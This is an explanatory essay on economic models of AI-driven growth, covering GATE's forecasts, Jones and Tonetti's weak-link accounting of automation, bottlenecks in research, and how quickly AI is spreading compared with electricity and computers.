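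With its standard settings, GATE produces growth of more than 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of them. The first result surprised Epoch AI because GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.6, low enough for the tasks still done by people to hold back output.

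Part of the explanation is that a large one-off gain looks like fast growth while it is happening. At that elasticity, and ignoring physical capital, an unlimited supply of machine labour for 30 percent of tasks would raise the output of labour about 2.5-fold if workers moved to the other 70 percent. Spread over five years, that gain is growth of 20 percent a year. If automation stopped at 30 percent, growth from this source would end. GATE reaches much higher growth because automation continues.

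Epoch AI tried to lower the model's growth rates by adding three assumptions: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and workers can't move to other tasks when machines take over theirs. With all three, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still passes 30 percent around full automation.

Some of the model's other results are hard to believe. In its standard version, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself called extremely unlikely in June 2025. The model also implies that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was 25 trillion dollars, or 24 percent of world output and 50 times the 500 billion dollars promised for OpenAI's Stargate project. Adding weaker research incentives and uncertain investors lowers the share only to about 15 percent. Epoch AI suggests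 that the world may be investing too little, since workers now earn about 50 trillion dollars a year and AI could take over much of their work. That is possible, but such a large gap between the model's results and actual investment is also evidence that the model leaves out something important.

Some critics think GATE overstates growth because it has no delay between a capability and its use, no separate treatment of the robots needed for physical work, and no firms with the power to restrict supply. In *On not feeling the AGI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds regulatory, legal and social obstacles to the list of omissions. Others think the model is too cautious because it leaves out growth in total factor productivity and doesn't allow AI to improve its own software rapidly without more chips or a much larger economy. These omissions may not cancel out, so criticism from both sides doesn't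 show that the model is about right.

In a debate published by Asterisk, one participant raised the broader concern that every economic model simplifies, and that a simplification that is harmless in ordinary times may matter a great deal far outside them. Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated before. But the historical record is little help with GATE's particular numbers, because the model's elasticity and automation costs come from an economy in which machines do a small part of the work.

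The models differ less on the effects of automation than on its speed. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, firms use AI for about 30 percent of the economy's tasks in 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year, close to GATE's result for the same share of tasks. But GATE counts the tasks AI can do, while Korinek and colleagues count the tasks firms use it for. They estimate that firms used AI for only about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, so their extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in about four years.

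## How tasks that resist automation slow growth

In many models that produce explosive growth, machines take over nearly all work, but some tasks may resist automation for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. They estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth, then simulate how much the tasks still left to people will slow it.

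### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Kremer, who linked population to the pace of invention, also published an "O-ring" model in 1993. It describes weak links, the essential tasks that hold back total output. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly inspired the model. Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle, and their failure destroyed a spacecraft whose other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of a car with some parts that could handle 300 miles an hour. The parts that can't will limit its top speed. Charles Jones points out that in research, computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

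In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how work whose productivity grows slowly comes to dominate an economy's costs, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a nurse can look after no more patients than a nurse could 50 years ago. Hospitals still have to raise nurses' pay as wages rise elsewhere, or the nurses will leave for other jobs. Nursing then becomes more expensive compared with factory goods, and if people can't easily do without it, they spend a growing share of their income on it.

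Baumol's cost disease slows growth because each task's productivity growth contributes to the total in proportion to spending on that task. Suppose two tasks start with equal spending and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Productivity grows at a constant 10 percent a year in one and 0.5 percent in the other, so total productivity grows by about 5.3 percent at first. After 25 years, the fast task accounts for 23 percent of spending and total growth is 2.7 percent. After 50 years, its share is 9 percent and total growth is 1.3 percent.

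Automation can cure the cost disease one task at a time, because a slow-improving task starts to improve at the speed of machines once a machine takes it over. Total growth therefore depends on the balance between machines getting cheaper, which shrinks their share of spending, and machines taking over more tasks, which increases it.

### What infinite productivity would be worth

Hulten's theorem gives the value of a small saving. Jones and Tonetti consider the opposite extreme, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Let a be the output of those tasks and b the output of all the others. The constant-elasticity formula is then

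Y^ρ = v × a^ρ + w × b^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and the weights v and w reflect how important each group is. In a competitive economy, each of the two terms makes up the same part of the total as its group's share of spending. If the first group's share is s, the second term equals (1 − s) × Y^ρ.

Now let a become infinite. With σ below one, ρ is negative, so a^ρ falls to zero and only the second term remains:

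(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × (old Y)^ρ

Taking both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

new Y / old Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1, so infinitely productive software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. For a much larger case, Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of labour income pays for cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, so s is one third. When σ is 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or about 19 percent (their paper gives 18). Conversable Economist also reports 19 percent but describes the automated part as half of all economic inputs, for which the formula would give 35 percent.

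| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The elasticity matters greatly in the larger case. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their standard value. One review of many studies argues for an elasticity of about 0.3 between capital and labour, and recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because firms can also replace workers by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

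The share of income that goes to the owners of computers also suggests that the elasticity is below one. If it were above one, the share would have grown as computing power became more plentiful. A chip now holds around 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. This is good evidence about the tasks computers have done so far, but weaker evidence about machines that could also do the tasks only people have done.

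The 19 percent figure also depends heavily on nothing else changing. It assumes that the cognitive workers, who earned half of all wages, don't take up other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double. With capital staying where it was, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. Many accountants would make poor electricians, at least at first, so the short-run gain could be closer to the lower figure. But it seems wrong to assume that nobody would move over a decade or two.

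Weak links also make losses larger than gains, so a sudden shift in output could be a fall. By the same formula, if a task has 2 percent of spending and an elasticity of 0.3, infinite output of that task would make the economy 0.9 percent larger, but losing 90 percent of the task's output would make the economy about 50 percent smaller. Charles Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, because someone could use a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

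### Automation and American growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use a task model, in which machine and worker cost the same at the moment when a firm switches from one to the other, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving at the task faster than a person would have. TFP growth is then

baseline + capital's share of income × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

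The baseline consists of people's own improvement at their tasks plus every other source, such as better products. For the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate

−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2 percent a year

On Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and this accounts for essentially all TFP growth. That leaves people's own improvement at about zero, which seems surprisingly low, but the official statistics already count education separately from TFP. They also doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, are much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than graduates were in 1950.

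They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had not taken over any more tasks after 1950. Machines' output would have become very cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42 percent. Growth would have depended on the tasks that people still did. TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower, so TFP would have risen by at most about 12 percent over the 73 years instead of 2.4-fold.

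The 87 percent figure is not a simple measure of how much growth automation "caused." *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports their estimate of that share as around half. By their strictest definition, which counts only the moment a task switches to machines, the share is zero. In separate calculations that freeze automation in 1987, the loss is about half of TFP growth in retail and software and 20 percent in the computer industry. These losses are smaller than 87 percent partly because they have less time to build up. The 87 percent figure also assumes that inventors barred from automating new tasks would have kept improving the old machines at exactly the same pace.

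### Asking a language model about the past

No official statistic records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model that looks up sources. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in years a decade apart, told the model to use only reputable empirical sources, and averaged the answers.

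According to these answers, machines did about 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share of tasks left to people therefore fell from 67 percent to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti call this the automation rate, and nearly everything else in their accounting depends on it.

This is an ingenious solution to a hard problem, but it is fragile. How to divide work into tasks is largely a matter of choice, and the model had to estimate what percentage of factories had automated, say, windshield installation in 1957. The printed instructions for the car industry even mention the "fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably left over from the instructions for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the estimates many times to see how much they vary.

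In their own check, if the true automation rate is half the model's figure, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the baseline rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent. Almost all TFP growth could then have come from something other than machines outpacing people. Halving the rate would mean that machines did about 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent, an error that seems quite possible for a measure of this kind. The check removes most of the evidence that machines improved quickly, but it doesn't prove that they improved slowly, because both gaps are lower bounds.

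The accounting also assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for them. This makes the assumption reasonable, though nobody has tested it on these data.

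Changing the elasticity weakens the finding less. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation in 1950 still removes 57 percent of growth. At 0.5 it removes 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines much more than people, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. The elasticity between tasks stays at 0.3, people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, and φ, which measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, is −2, as in the economy-wide estimates.

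One simulation by Jones and Tonetti continues the pattern of the past 70 years. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. Jones and Tonetti run this simulation with three different assumptions about the last tasks and get very different results.

| Tasks left to people in the long run | Eventual growth per year |
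|---|---|
| None | explosive |
| A share that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | 19% |
| 3 percent of all tasks | 0.5% |

For the next 75 years, however, the three paths look the same, because the last few tasks make little difference while people still do many others. An economist in 2075 who saw growth of 2.5 percent could not tell from that alone whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation. The slow decades in this simulation are therefore no evidence against explosive growth later, and a model that ends in an explosion need not have a sudden shift near the present.

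The other simulation lets machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, when they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020 and rises to 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The weak links and the elasticity are the same in both simulations, so faster improvement in machines is enough to change the outlook from a barely visible acceleration to growth near 10 percent within 20 years.

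Permanent weak links put a limit on this process, but the limit may be a long way off. Suppose people always do 3 percent of tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the rest. Starting from the 2023 figures, with 19 percent of tasks left to people and a labour share of 58 percent, output per worker in this model can still rise by a factor of about

(19/3)^(1/0.7) × (1/0.58)^(0.3/0.7) = 14 × 1.26 ≈ 18

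before growth depends only on people getting better. Most of the increase comes from workers moving into the few tasks that remain. An 18-fold rise spread over 30 years is growth of 10 percent a year. The claim that some work will always need people is thus compatible with decades of very fast growth, if displaced workers can do that work and people want much more of it.

### How far to trust the simulations

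The fast simulation starts with American growth jumping to 4.2 percent in 2020, but actual growth did not jump to that rate and stay there. A lower starting rate delays the explosion. A rough formula in Jones and Tonetti's appendix puts it 1/(1.06 × starting growth rate) years away, which is 22 years from a start at 4.2 percent but 47 years from a start at 2 percent. The full simulation takes longer, nearly 40 years from its start at 4.2 percent. Its largest single change, from the actual 2 percent to 4.2 percent, is an assumption about the starting year that the model does not explain. The simulation is better read as a description of what would follow if machines everywhere began to improve like computers than as a forecast with dates.

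The slow simulation is sensitive in a different way. When the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes if

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

is greater than one. Here 0.5 is people's yearly improvement in percent, 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. The dividing line is an automation rate of 1.75 percent, and the measured rate is 1.7 percent. No survey by a language model can settle which side of that line the economy is on. At half the measured rate, long-run growth would be about 1.3 percent a year instead of 19. Close to the line the difference takes a century or more to appear, so this uncertainty affects the distant future much more than the next few decades.

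Holding the elasticity at 0.3 throughout is also hard to justify. The estimates behind it come from modest changes in the prices of capital and labour, whereas the simulations apply it to machines that become almost free. Given time and a strong enough incentive, firms can redesign a product so it no longer needs the scarce task, as banks did when they closed branches and moved customers online. This would raise the elasticity in the long run. But the elasticity could also be lower at the extremes, since extra software may do very little for a patient who needs lifting. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. They report that a version with new products gives many of the same predictions, but leave a full treatment to later work.

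The figures have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti warn in their March 2026 paper that the numbers may change. In January they had put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more in every sector, using a slightly different definition, and by March the minimum was 3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives 13 percent growth by 2040 for Jones's fastest scenario, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", compared with 9.6 percent in the March paper. The main result, that weak links slow a growth explosion but don't prevent it, has not changed.

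### How fast automation would have to be

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide between the two camps largely to economists' belief in weak links. The model suggests that the pace of automation may matter more. If the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant, each extra percentage point in the automation rate adds 1.43 points to growth, even at an elasticity of 0.3. Starting from the historical record, this gives:

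| Growth per year | Automation rate needed | Time for the tasks left to people to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 10% | 7.3% | 9.5 years |
| 30% | 21% | 3.3 years |

Growth of 10 percent therefore requires automation at about four times its past pace. The computer industry, one of the fastest to automate, did so at only 4.2 percent a year over three decades. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, firms go from using AI for 1.4 percent of work to about 30 percent in four years. That amounts to 8 or 9 percent a year, although they define tasks differently. The model allows such a pace, but no whole economy has automated that fast, and the fast growth would last only if that pace continued into work like nursing and building repairs.

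Davidson and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion starting from a scenario of explosive growth. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn their six-year singularity "if task automation advances sufficiently fast." This condition is important because an explosion requires machines to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Their result and the slow simulation are both possible in the same kind of economy, and differ mainly in how quickly machines learn to do the tasks they can't do yet.

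### Bottlenecks inside research

Machines might learn those tasks sooner if AI speeds up research, but research has weak links of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who has also written with Charles Jones, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. In the model, progress depends on how many of the lab's tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how easily one task can make up for another.

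About a third of research spending goes on things other than people. Suppose all of that third pays for machines, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the machines become infinitely good at everything they already do. Research then speeds up by a factor of (3/2)², or 2.25. This limit is higher than the 1.5 from Jones and Tonetti's formula with the same numbers, because here the lab can use the money it saves on machines to hire more researchers. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, and telescopes, particle accelerators and buildings stayed as they are, the limit would be 1.44.

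Taking over more of the researchers' own tasks raises the limit much further.

| Share of researchers' present tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Making research ten times faster requires AI to take over slightly more than half of researchers' current tasks, even if it is infinitely good at them. If it does 80 percent of them, it only has to make machines about ten times as productive as they are now. On these numbers, the country of geniuses in a data centre that Dario Amodei has imagined could not make research ten times faster if more than half of researchers' tasks had to happen outside a computer.

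The evidence for an elasticity of about 0.5 comes from a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. It found that research inputs were complements in every field, with an elasticity of roughly 0.5 in the median field. But the study compared teams made up of different people, so it measures how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak one. That may be a poor guide to how far a machine can make up for a missing experiment. Jones also argues more directly from experience. Inverting the matrix for a large statistical study would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced millions of times faster.

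The limits should differ greatly between fields. Work in pure mathematics or software design is nearly all thinking, so a very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. Drug development and particle physics need experiments that take time and equipment. AI research lies in between, since much of it is programming but it also needs a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines how a continuing need for people, computing power or data could break the loop in which AI improves AI. It also describes a way around the problem, in which higher output pays for more computing power and data.

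More computing power does not remove every bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Simple models include only the second. They imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, which is hard to believe if some of the tasks are too difficult for any of the students.

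Faster research also has to pass through the rest of the economy, where Benjamin Jones expects a "double bottleneck." Suppose AI speeds up research tenfold in the fields behind half of all spending, so that productivity there grows by 10 percent a year instead of 1, while the other half stays at 1 percent. Total productivity growth rises from 1 to 5.5 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two halves, Baumol's cost disease then lowers growth, but only to 4.5 percent after ten years and 3.2 percent after 25. The slow half of the economy makes the initial increase smaller and erodes it over decades, but growth still rises suddenly.

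## Why new technologies take time to spread, and whether AI does

A machine that removes a bottleneck raises output only once firms use it, and adoption has often taken decades. Some models that produce explosive growth, such as GATE, leave out this delay. The cause of the delay determines whether it would turn a sudden transformation into a gradual one.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of firms that use a new technology usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms adopt it. Plotted over time, this share forms a stretched S. Economists have two standard explanations for this shape.

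One is that firms learn from each other. A firm adopts the technology after seeing it work somewhere else. At first there are few users to learn from, and at the end there are few firms left to persuade, so adoption is fastest in the middle. If F is the share of firms that have adopted,

yearly increase in F = r × F × (1 − F)

where r measures how quickly firms learn. This equation produces what mathematicians call a logistic curve, which takes 4.4/r years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

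The other explanation is that every firm knows about the technology but waits until it pays. Suppose 10 percent of firms would save more than 130,000 dollars a year with a new machine, 10 percent would save less than 70,000, and most of the rest would save around 100,000. As the yearly cost of the machine falls, each firm buys one when the cost drops below what it would save. Adoption is again fastest in the middle, when the cost passes 100,000 dollars, because most firms would save about that much. Adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent in 30 years if the cost falls by 2,000 dollars a year, and in 5 years if it falls by 12,000.

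Neither explanation implies a particular speed of adoption. The table shows how that speed affects growth if the technology eventually raises output by 50 percent and firms adopt it along a logistic curve.

| Time from 10 to 90 percent adoption | Early growth in the number of users | Largest addition to yearly economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 16% a year | 1.5 points |
| 15 years | 34% a year | 3 points |
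| 10 years | 55% a year | 4.4 points |
| 5 years | 141% a year | 9 points |

The total gain is the same in every row, so even the fastest adoption produces only a burst of growth. A lasting increase in growth requires a series of such technologies. If one arrived every ten years, they would eventually add about 4 percent a year on average, however long each took to spread. Slow adoption can therefore stretch the rise in growth over several decades, but it can't prevent it.

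The S-curve shows how many users a technology has, but not how much they use it. A factory with one electric lamp counts as a user of electricity, just like a factory with a motor on every machine. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't spread along a logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively people use them.

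### Why electricity took forty years

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had been buying them for years while productivity growth stayed low, a puzzle economists now call the Solow paradox. The economic historian Paul David responded in 1990 that the same thing had happened with electricity. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper, sets out the comparison.

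A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, retell this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Factories also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and they could learn what worked only by experimenting. The benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

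By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half some 20 years later. A logistic curve through those two points takes 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, the same as the slowest row in the table. Adoption was slow partly because the new layout worked best in a different kind of factory building, and an owner whose old one was still sound had good reason to wait.

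The wait for computers to raise productivity growth also ended. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, saw signs of a coming phase of faster TFP growth. US productivity growth did rise from about 1995, then slowed again after a decade. Electricity and computers each added roughly a percentage point to yearly growth at their peak, according to the comparisons Aghion and Bunel used in their forecast. So growth can accelerate noticeably after a long delay, but neither technology came close to causing a growth explosion.

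### Are the lags getting shorter?

Technologies other than electricity have also had long lags. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

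The second paper reports that newer technologies have arrived with shorter lags, and Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, draws the same conclusion from the earlier data. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also find that differences between countries have shrunk three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

The 47-year average is a poor forecast for AI in the United States. It measures how long a technology takes to reach a given country, including the poorest, after being invented anywhere. It doesn't measure how long the technology takes to spread within the country that invented it. AI takes almost no time to reach new countries, since a chatbot released online can reach most of the world within days.

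A country that gets a technology early may still not use it widely. Comin and Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2013) that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them.

Stokey also describes a later finding by Comin and Mestieri that, once a technology has arrived, it spreads at the same speed across countries, though that speed differs between technologies. If that is right, the speed depends largely on the technology itself. An average across steamships, telephones and tractors is then weak evidence about how fast AI will spread, unless AI shares whatever made them slow.

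### Investment that the statistics miss

Reorganising a firm also distorts the productivity figures. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) studies this effect for general-purpose technologies. To benefit from one, a firm has to invent new processes and products and train its staff. National accounts measure this investment badly because its results are less visible than a machine.

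Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make goods worth 100, and it moves 5 of them off production to redesign its processes. Output falls to 95, so the firm appears 5 percent less productive, although the five are creating something valuable. When they finish and return to production, the new process raises output to 110. Measured productivity then rises 16 percent, from 95 to 110, even though the firm is only 10 percent above where it began, and part of that 10 percent is the return on the earlier investment. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain, official figures understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, which gives the J-curve its name.

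They estimated that, after correcting for such investment, US TFP was 11.3 percent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for much of the effect. These estimates imply that the official statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. An error of that size could easily hide the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expects from AI, but not growth of 10 percent. The error may be larger today, because firms are investing far more in AI.

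The present looks like the start of a J-curve. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, point out that AI investment has surged since late 2022 while US TFP growth has stayed close to its historical average. In their model, measured productivity falls while firms reorganise and then rises as adoption proceeds. But the early data would look much the same if the investment never paid off, so the fact that a J-curve can explain why gains haven't appeared yet is not evidence that they will.

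### The case that AI will spread like earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They separate four steps: inventing AI methods, building products with them, individual decisions to use those products, and the wider changes in firms and laws that heavy use requires. Each step has its own speed limits, so very fast progress in the first need not speed up the last.

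AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A tool the company Epic built to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

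Learning from experience is also slower outside a computer. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because each round on public roads had to be small enough to be safe. Much of what office workers know about their jobs is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each firm.

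Narayanan and Kapoor also think that figures on AI adoption are misleading. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text or images. It spread faster than personal computers, which reached 20 percent within three years. But computers were expensive, and most people used AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that AI often speeds up work that wasn't causing delays. Earlier technologies had already sped up the easy steps, and the remaining obstacles are often regulations or old institutions. American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In law, faster work can lead both sides to do more of it, with no benefit to anyone else.

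This is a good argument that AI will spread slowly in hospitals, courts and transport. It is less convincing for the large part of the economy where mistakes do little harm and nobody needs permission. But one of their own examples suggests that when the obstacle is habit, a change in a product can sometimes remove it for hundreds of millions of people at once. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT select the model automatically.

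### What could make AI faster

According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 20 to 40 percent in two years, because AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking. The internet took about five years to reach the same level of adoption. Using existing infrastructure removes one source of delay, but factories that installed electric motors didn't see the larger gains until they reorganised.

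The computers that run AI have to be built and powered. The wait for some gas turbines used to generate electricity has grown from two years to more than five, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues.

AI also improves while firms use it. A factory owner who bought a motor in 1900 still had the same motor in 1910, but a firm that has connected its records to an AI model can often switch to a better one at little extra cost. How much this helps depends on which costs hold firms back. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve paper, distinguishes the cost of running a model from the cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems.

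Running costs are falling fast. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Even if some firms gained ten times as much from AI as others, costs falling at that rate would make it worthwhile for the firms that gain least about two years after those that gain most. So if running costs were the main obstacle, adoption would be very quick. Integration costs are hard to observe, so nobody can say whether they are falling at a similar rate. Rapid progress also gives firms a reason to wait, because a firm that redesigns its work around this year's model may have to do it again next year.

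AI would differ most from electricity if it could do the reorganising itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that advanced AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own use. Competition between firms and between countries would add to the pressure to adopt it. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project goes further and expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter.

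Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design won't remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

Both sides are partly right, because AI could remove some obstacles more easily than others. A capable enough AI could cheaply convert old software, write down how a department works and train its staff. But more intelligence may not much shorten the wait for a clinical trial or a court ruling, because little of that wait is work. Firms that AI can't easily reorganise might also lose business to new ones that have no old habits to change. Younger firms already adopt AI more often than older ones, according to the same Chinese report.

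The evidence so far shows that AI spreads at very different speeds in different industries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants take one to four years to spread widely among software developers. Medical AI that diagnoses as well as people in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Experts expect self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030.

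A wait of three to five years is short compared with the 40 years for electricity, and waiting to adopt a technology is different from adopting it slowly. If every industry waited five years and then adopted AI within five more, growth would jump just as much, only later. Delays make growth gradual when some industries wait much longer than others. That seems likely for AI because software is so different from medicine or driving.

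### Adoption, capability and output in 2026

American workers and firms use AI widely but not heavily. More than 40 percent of workers use AI at work and about 10 percent do so every day, according to 金融界's report on the Federal Reserve staff paper. Estimates of the share of firms using AI vary with the wording of the question and the firms surveyed, from about 20 percent in the Census Bureau's survey to between 58 and 78 percent in others. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) puts the Census figure at about 18 percent at the end of 2025, so it has changed little since then.

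Firms that use AI tend to use it in only a few departments, such as IT or marketing, and relatively little in research and development, where it might do most for long-run growth. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and also found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Measured productivity gains were smaller than those the executives reported. The gains seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from cutting costs, so forecasts that only add up cost savings may miss part of the effect.

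Capability has risen much faster than use. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

Even a rise that large may save firms little at first. Suppose a freelancer charges 1,000 dollars for a project, while an AI attempt costs 250 dollars, mostly to pay someone to check the result. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying AI first raises the average cost to 1,225 dollars. At 41.3 percent it lowers the cost to 837 dollars, a saving of 16 percent, and at 90 percent the saving would be 65 percent. Trying AI first saves money only above a success rate of 25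 percent, so in this example progress up to that point would have had no effect on output. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, because the client has already described the work to an outsider.

AI has had little visible effect on productivity statistics so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and persistent effects.

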